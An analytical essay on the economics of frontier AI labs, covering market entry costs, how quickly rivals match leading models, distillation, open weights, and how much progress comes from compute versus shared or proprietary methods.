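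The experienced staff a new lab needs are usually its founders. Former OpenAI executives started Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati followed with Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever's company had raised more than $1 billion by November 2025, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. A billion dollars pays for about six weeks of a one-gigawatt data centre.

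The cost of data is harder to estimate. A newcomer needs trillions of words of text, worked examples from experts and, ideally, records of what real users ask for and where the model fails. The OECD warns of a feedback loop in which the lab with the most users gets the best data, improves its model and attracts more users. It also warns that exclusive deals could keep good data from rivals.

The lead has changed hands often, though, which would be unlikely if the loop were strong. Google's jump on the Intelligence Index in autumn 2026 is also hard to attribute to a sudden improvement in the data from its users. Newcomers can also start from published data or train on a stronger model's answers. The loop may matter more for long office and coding tasks, where the useful records are kept in customers' own systems.

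Unpublished know-how means knowing which methods still work at full scale. A frontier lab gains this knowledge through failed experiments, which used much of the other 90% of OpenAI's research computing. A follower can skip many of these experiments by copying, or sometimes just by learning that something can be done.

Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in their figures. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the pattern, but its share may be only about 12% if its video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With three companies and wide error margins, the shares provide very little evidence. More strikingly, Z.ai and MiniMax each built competitive products with less than 5% of OpenAI's research computing budget, although neither was at the frontier.

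### Customers

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, and about 250 that had spent at least $10 million. Rijo also reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A new lab has to win over companies that already build their work around another lab's model.

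The simplest way to attract users is to charge less. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Even Anthropic gave up about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026. But low prices bring in users more easily than they bring in revenue, as the Chinese firms' small revenues show. Google, Meta and Amazon can attract users more easily by putting a new model into products that people already use.

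### How many labs the market can support

A standard model from economics shows how these costs limit the number of labs. Suppose that identical firms sell the same product, and that each has to pay a fixed cost *F* to be in the market at all. *S* is the size of the market, measured by how much customers value the product above the cost of serving them. With *N* firms, each earns

*S* ÷ (*N* + 1)²

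before paying the fixed cost. Earnings fall quickly as *N* rises, because every new firm both takes some of the sales and pushes down the price. Firms keep entering until these earnings only just cover *F*, so that

*N* = √(*S* ÷ *F*) − 1

If *S* is 36 times *F*, the market supports five firms. Each earns *S* ÷ 36, which equals *F*. A sixth firm would cut everyone's earnings to *S* ÷ 49, or about 0.73*F*, and all six would lose money. If the market grows fourfold while the fixed cost stays the same, it can support 11 firms. But if the fixed cost also grows fourfold, the number stays at five.

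Frontier AI looks much more like the case in which both *S* and *F* grow. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 4.7-fold in 2025, and went from $30 billion to $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). If *S* grew 4.7-fold and *F* grew three- to fourfold, in line with the two labs' spending on computing, a market with room for five labs would have room for about six a year later. This estimate is rough at best, because revenue isn't the same as *S*, and much of the spending on computing goes on serving customers, which isn't a fixed cost.

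A bigger market makes it worthwhile to spend more on building the best model, because customers will pay a lot more for it. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which others build products), but they expect economies of scale to push the market towards fewer firms. Fierce competition and a small number of firms are compatible in the free-entry model, because five firms can compete hard enough to earn no profit while a sixth still can't afford to join.

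The same formula implies that more labs can survive a step behind the frontier than at it. Matsuoka estimates that matching the previous generation of models, by building on published weights, costs about a fortieth as much as a new frontier run. If the fixed cost is 40 times lower and the market is a tenth as large, roughly the ratio of Chinese to American revenue, then *S* ÷ *F* rises from 36 to 144, and the number of labs the market can support rises from five to 11. Those 11 labs would depend on somebody continuing to publish strong weights.

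### Who has got in

xAI is the best evidence that money can still buy a place at the frontier. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and by the end of 2025 its two main data centres held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best model.

By then xAI had already rented much of this capacity to Anthropic, and Matsuoka had classed both xAI and Meta as "former AI labs". That label was premature for xAI, which released Grok 4.6 a month later and plans to expand its larger site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Still, xAI had acquired chips faster than customers, and the lease suggests that the chips were worth more to Anthropic, which had enough customers to use them.

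Moonshot and DeepSeek got near the frontier with far less. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On a test of attacking web-browser software, Kimi K3 beat every earlier open-weight model but never ran code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would see a smaller gap.

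Mistral and Amazon also seem to be aiming near the frontier. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, according to The Next Web. Amazon released Ergo, also an open-weight model, in December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Amazon owns more chips than almost anyone and runs one of the largest cloud businesses, so a shortage of chips or customers can't explain the gap. The remaining explanations are staff, know-how or a deliberate choice to compete on price.

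Start-ups founded by former lab researchers have plenty of know-how but few chips. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines was near the top of the Intelligence Index in November 2026. Some of these companies have other goals. Periodic Labs works on AI for science, and Yann LeCun left Meta to pursue models that reason about the physical world. These start-ups may influence the direction of research more than its speed, because they can test ideas that the big labs have neglected. If one of those ideas works, though, trying it at full scale will probably require a larger company's chips.

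## How one lab's advance reaches the others

A lab that can't match the leader's spending can still learn from the leader's work. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones. How much a follower gains depends on how the knowledge reaches it, because a published paper, a new hire and a downloadable model each provide something different.

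### Papers, people and proof that it works

When a lab publishes a method in a research paper, engineers at other labs write their own version, try it on a small model and use it in a large training run if the gain holds up. Papers usually leave out the training data, the variants that failed and the settings that keep a very large run stable, so the other labs still need to run many experiments of their own.

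Published papers help the richest labs too. DeepSeek has published a way to reduce the working memory a model needs and a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that needs less computation, and any American lab could adopt both. Some methods even help richer labs more. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, saves more computation the larger the training run is.

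Researchers who change labs bring much of what papers omit, including which ideas failed and roughly why. They can't bring the chips, or lawfully bring the code or data. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, but higher pay mostly draws people to the big American labs. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring therefore probably spreads knowledge faster among the leading labs than from them to Chinese labs.

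Sometimes a rival only needs to know that something can be done, which Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect. The rival learns nothing about the method, but no longer risks spending months on something impossible. For example, after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, despite having little public information.

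Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model that used it, and the leading lab would be improving in the meantime.

### Distillation and open weights

In distillation, a lab that is behind sends many questions to a leading lab's model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce the rest. It doesn't need to know how the leading lab trained its model. DeepSeek tried distillation with its own reasoning model, R1, using R1's answers to train small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, and 62% on a graduate-level science test, against R1's 71.5%. One with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

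Distillation uses little text by the standards of pre-training. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. The copying lab still has to build its own practice tasks and reinforcement learning system, because models acquire much of their skill at long tasks by trial and error. The leading lab can also refuse to serve customers it suspects of distilling its models.

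Outsiders find it hard to tell whether one lab has copied another's model. In June 2026, researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GPT-5.5 had been out for less than eight weeks, long enough for some extra post-training but hardly for a new model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains the next version's good scores more simply, saying that Z.ai is very good at building models and has been working on this line since 2021, though it may also have distilled other labs' models.

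When a lab releases a model's weights, rivals get the finished model and can distil it without an account that the lab could close. But they don't get the training data or the record of failed attempts, so building on the model is much easier for them than building its successor.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Earlier models mostly answered straight away, but OpenAI had trained o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning first, trying different approaches and correcting its mistakes.

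OpenAI's announcement described the general method, large-scale reinforcement learning on these chains of reasoning. Its graphs showed scores rising steadily with more of this training and when the model spent longer on each question. Rivals could see from this where to put their computing power. OpenAI didn't disclose the algorithm, the reward system, the training problems or the amount of computing. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, and showed a summary instead. That made distillation harder, because the reasoning is the most valuable part to copy.

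Rivals therefore had to work out how to reward good reasoning without grades for the individual steps. DeepSeek published a simple method with R1 on 20 January 2025. It gave its existing base model, V3, problems with checkable answers, had it make many attempts at each one, and reinforced the attempts that did better than the average for that problem. DeepSeek also tried scoring each step with a second model and searching through a branching tree of possible steps, but reported that it had failed to make either of these more elaborate methods work.

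DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online on 20 November 2024, just under ten weeks after o1-preview. Alibaba followed eight days later with a preview of its own reasoning model, QwQ. Anthropic added extended reasoning to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. At the end of March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests.

*How far behind are open models?* puts R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview because it matched several of o1-preview's test scores. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had released the full version of o1, which was better than o1-preview. R1 scored 139 on the ECI, between o1-mini at 137 and the full o1 at 143, though these scores come from slightly different versions of the index. Grogan (2026) writes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that R1 matched or exceeded o1, which is true of some tests but not of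 this index.

Grogan also gives R1's training cost as under $6 million, about a thousandth of the $5 billion to $10 billion that Amodei had predicted for frontier models. The $6 million comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, in which DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. That covers the final training run of V3. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek pointed out, along with salaries and the purchase price of the chips. It also leaves out the training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at only $294,000.

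If final training runs made up the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (about 10% to 23%), all the research computing behind R1 would still have cost only about $25 million to $60 million. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as many arithmetic operations as training o1, but the figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o.

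DeepSeek released R1's weights as well as its method, so the next labs to follow had much less to rediscover. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese companies started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success and came close to the best open models in about six months.

### How long the lags are

The gap between the leader and the next lab is the most relevant one for replaceability. It can be worked out from the ECI scores and release dates that Epoch AI publishes:

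| Leading model | Released | First rival to match its score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2 weeks |
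| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 weeks |

The average lag is seven weeks, but the individual figures are uncertain. For example, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 differ by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty interval around each score is about ten points wide. The average may also be a little low, because GPT-5.4 Pro came out in early March and neither Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in April nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in May matched it.

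Open-weight models are further behind. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far back it had to go to find a leading model that was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average was four months. This rule is generous because the open model counts as level if it wins in just 5% of simulated repeats of the comparison. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

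The average gap in points suggests a similar figure. Open models trailed the frontier by 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace since the first reasoning models, which is about 14 points a year.

Epoch AI uses a stricter rule to compare countries, counting two models as equal only if they are within one point of each other. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

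The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) computes the lag differently, with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and test questions as exam questions, and finds the ability scores and difficulty scores that best fit the results. The chance that a model with ability *θ* solves a question of difficulty *δ* is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given question. CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. That lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would solve 93% of the questions on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

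The choice of test can double the measured lag. The results below are all for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. They come from three sources: yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a later assessment by CAISI (2026), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
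|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks on a network (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The lag is longest on the longest tasks, although UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. By October, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind on hacking. The lag was also about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

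### Why public lags can mislead

Developers can tune their models for well-known tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a public science test, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote.

*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 tests. It divides each test's scores into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measures how long after the first closed model an open model reached each step. The lag is four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Tuning to public tests may not explain all of the difference, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score.

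Estimates of the American lead can vary widely, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought in July 2026 that the model could cut the lead to "weeks". On 35 tests that Moonshot chose, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But it did much worse than the newest American models on government hacking tests. An estimate of weeks may be right for the skills Moonshot chose to test, but not for AI in general.

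Easy tests also hide differences, because every good model gets nearly full marks. On three mathematics tests, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. Near the top of a scale, a gap of that size could be many months of work, so it doesn't mean that China is nearly level.

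The hardest problem to correct for is that labs hold models back. Outsiders measure the time between two releases, but what matters for replaceability is the time between the two labs reaching the same ability:

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If a leading lab holds a finished model for three months before releasing it and a follower holds its own for one, a four-month gap between the releases means a true lag of six months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*, and released it seven months later. It announced o3 in December 2024 but released it the following April. Grok 4 matched o3 within 12 weeks of the release but more than six months after the announcement, although OpenAI may have improved o3 between those dates.

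Some models never get a general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. TheWhiteBox's *China's first frontier model* reports an Epoch AI estimate that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability.

### Whether secrecy has made the lags longer

The evidence that leading labs publish less is mostly anecdotal. In the ChinaTalk piece, which dates from after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023, a speaker described frontier work as "closed-door research now" and thought open models were falling further behind. OpenAI's silence about how it trained o1 fits that description. Google, by contrast, published the Transformer in full in 2017.

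But more secrecy hasn't consistently meant longer lags. OpenAI disclosed very little about GPT-4, and Chinese developers took 14 months to pass it. They later came within four months of the American frontier, although the American labs had not become noticeably more open. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. But on hacking, UK AISI found that the gap narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in 2026.

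Secrecy probably slows followers down, but other changes have been large enough to hide the effect. Chinese labs now publish much of what American labs keep secret. Distillation works without any published research. If the gap is growing again, the American labs' faster purchases of chips could explain it just as well as secrecy could.

### How long a discovery stays with one lab

Among the leading labs, a public lead in general ability usually lasts from a few weeks to about four months. The shortest leads are too brief for the second lab to have copied the first. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro, so it must have been well into development when Gemini 3 Pro came out. If Google had never released Gemini 3 Pro, users would probably have had an equally good model three weeks later.

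A new method can take longer to spread. OpenAI had reasoning models to itself for about ten weeks after it showed the first one, and for some unknown period before that. DeepSeek needed about four months to match o1-preview. But OpenAI had already shown DeepSeek and the others that the approach worked and that more computing would improve it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, they could have taken considerably longer, but how much longer is unclear.

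Each advance seems to spread to other labs within a year, but a lab that keeps making new ones can stay six months ahead indefinitely. Grogan concludes from cheap, capable open models that large-scale pre-training gives no lasting advantage, yet Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American.

A lab can keep a discovery to itself for longer by using it only internally. Rivals then have no product to distil and no proof that the method works. They can catch up only by hiring the lab's staff or making the same discovery themselves.

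## How much progress comes from compute, shared ideas and a lab's own methods

The more discoveries contribute to progress, the more a lab gains by keeping one to itself. If better models come mostly from more training compute, any rival with enough chips can catch up. But if they come mostly from private methods, rivals can't replace a lab that stops work just by spending more money.

### What 809 models show

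In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to measure how much compute, shared ideas and a lab's own methods each contribute to progress. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

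They first adjusted the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. They then converted them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so that 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes 1. Their equation is

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect is shared progress, the improvement that all developers made at about the same time. It has one value for each of three periods of up to a year. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is how much better a company's models perform than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remaining difference in performance is specific to the individual model.

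Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. The table shows this conversion for a model that would otherwise score 50%.

| Change | Equivalent increase in compute | Added log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 10× | 0.79 | 69% |
| Shared progress, first period to last | 7.5× | 0.69 | 67% |
| DeepSeek instead of a small developer | 2.3× | 0.28 | 57% |
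| Microsoft instead of a small developer | 60.5× | 1.41 | 80% |
| A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency instead of the 10th, same developer | 41× | 1.27 | 78% |

Mertens and colleagues also split up the variation in scores. They added compute, period and developer to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each improved the fit (a Shapley decomposition). Compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the ten major developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains only 3% to 10%.

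Shared progress can be very valuable even though its figure is low. A method that everybody adopts improves every model without making them differ much, so it explains little of the variation between them.

The remaining 32% to 47% of the variation is between individual models, and it produces the 41-fold spread. If a company released two models in the same period with the same compute, and the one at the 10th percentile scored 50%, the one at the 90th percentile would score 78%. Some models specialise in other tasks, and some training runs turn out better than others. This remaining variation also includes errors in the compute figures and anything a company learned partway through the two and a half years, because the developer effect is held constant over that period. But if even part of the spread comes from luck or trial and error, a company can't reliably repeat its best result, and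 a rival that copies one of its recipes may not be able to either.

### The best models

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute far more to compute. They find that it accounts for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last. They conclude that scale, rather than proprietary technology, drives performance at the frontier.

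Those percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ operations, almost a million times less than Llama 2 70B used. A higher starting point would give compute a smaller share.

GPT-4.5 scored 85% and Llama 2 70B scored 30%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3. Differences specific to the two models subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its size predicted.

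But the comparison exaggerates how fast the frontier was moving. In it, GPT-4.5 uses 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which came out only 19 months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, or 9 to 13 times over 19 months. Llama 2 70B wasn't really at the frontier, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before it. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outside estimate, and OpenAI has never disclosed the model's size.

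If frontier compute grew about elevenfold, it added about 0.8 to the log-odds, only slightly more than the 0.7 from shared progress. Compute also seems to raise scores less among larger models. Mertens and colleagues find that, among the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, which raises a score from 50% to 61% instead of 69%. At that rate, even a 5,000-fold increase explains about 70% of GPT-4.5's advantage rather than all of it.

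Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the estimates for closed models. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute is still the largest contributor, at 1.5. However, the four contributions in the table for this version add up to 1.2, while the printed total is 2.5 and the two models' scores imply about 1.8, so the table contains at least one error.

### How good the evidence on "secret sauce" is

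The developer effects are least certain for the labs that matter most here. OpenAI's models are estimated to be about ten times as efficient as a small developer's, but a rough 95% interval runs from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The effects for Anthropic and xAI aren't statistically significant either. The clearest evidence of special methods is for Microsoft and Nvidia, which were mostly making small models.

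Some of that efficiency came from other models. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth of the compute of the first model to do so. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into the smaller version. Minitron's compute figure covers about 100 billion training tokens and leaves out the larger model's training. A company that distils can therefore appear to have a secret method when its efficiency actually comes from the larger model.

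DeepSeek V3 has the opposite problem, because it was much more efficient than it looks in these data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The compute figure of 10²⁵·⁸ operations matches a count of all 671 billion. Counting only the active parameters gives about an eighteenth of that figure.

Almost all of the estimated 7.5-fold gain from shared progress came between the first period and the second, and none came between the second and the third. Developers surely kept learning from each other after mid-2024, so the mix of models in the sample may have changed, which would make the estimate less reliable.

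The results above all come from one test. On another test, of difficult mathematics, Mertens and colleagues find that shared progress was worth an 11-fold increase in compute, and that the spread within developers was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on the first test. They attribute around 75% of progress at the frontier to compute, so the overall result is similar, but methods matter somewhat more.

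A larger gap is that the study leaves out reasoning models, because the data didn't include the compute they use while answering. It reports that adding ten of them, including o1, makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. Reasoning models have since taken over the frontier, so the study describes the period just before a new method changed how much progress depends on scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

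### Where the shared ideas came from

Every shared idea started with a particular person or lab. Google published the Transformer, for example, and other labs then adopted it. A regression on models from 2022 onwards can't measure the effect of Google's discovery, because nearly every model in the sample is a Transformer. Estimating how much single discoveries contributed requires looking at an earlier period.

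*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. It still estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind that number. They trained small Transformers, removed one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly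 overlap.

Some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold for weak models to 29-fold for the better ones. Extrapolated to the scale of 2017, it is about 77-fold. The slopes they measured imply that the advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

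Their reconstruction for 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² operations, has three parts:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The second part corrects a mistake in the rules that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more training data. The share for data was too small. DeepMind published the correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, in 2022.

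The first two parts make up 88% of the reconstructed gain on a log scale. Both came from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. If the reconstruction is right, most of the field's shared progress up to 2023 began as two discoveries that one company made and chose to publish.

The number 352 is an extrapolation, though. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's slope would change the result a lot at 2023 scale. Researchers also spent years learning how to train large Transformers but never did the same for LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is still 6.5 times as large as 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better training data may explain part of the difference.

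In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly by training small models on different combinations of training recipes and text collections. They used one openly published recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a lab could get either one without the other.

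This matters for secrecy because a dataset is harder to recreate than a formula in a paper. But Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for large models, which can learn even from mediocre text. They also think that much of the work on model design was valuable mainly because it kept very large training runs from breaking down, which let labs use more compute, so efficiency is the wrong way to judge it.

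It is hard to divide the credit between compute and ideas because some methods save more compute at larger scales. The Transformer would have been a modest improvement if nobody had trained large models, and much of the extra compute would have been wasted without the Transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods seem to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. At the 2025 scale, they cut it by a factor of only 2.5. The extra saving depends on both the new methods and the larger run.

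Methods have been improving quickly, however progress is divided among compute, shared ideas and a lab's own methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, though changing the statistical assumptions can change some estimates nearly tenfold. The 7.5-fold gain in the MIT study equals about 3.5-fold a year.

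Larger labs benefit more from these algorithmic improvements. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at small scale, around 10¹⁶ operations, algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware. A small lab may miss an important idea because it can help very little, or even hurt performance, in small runs. The few labs that can afford large experiments therefore have an advantage in finding the next important idea.

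### What OpenAI's training record adds

Until 22 November 2026, outsiders had no direct measure of how a frontier lab's pre-training had improved. That day, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss on a text. One looks up the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A lower loss means the model predicted the text better. For the text, OpenAI used code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

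GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI linked a loss of about 0.76 with its breakthroughs in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40% and the mathematics model about 47%.

The research organisation METR fitted a trend to these data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

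Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

Post-training produced large gains. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, that 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

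Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss and found that later ones still scored higher. Scores at the same loss rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, about half of recent progress has come from outside pre-training.

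The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss could have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used chips that had been available all along. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the leading explanation. It fits the timing well. If it is right, the change in trend reflects unusually slow progress before as much as unusually fast progress now.

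We can't tell from the record how much of the progress was due to compute, because OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, a lower loss could mean a better method or just a bigger training run. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and it isn't clear that the figures account for that.

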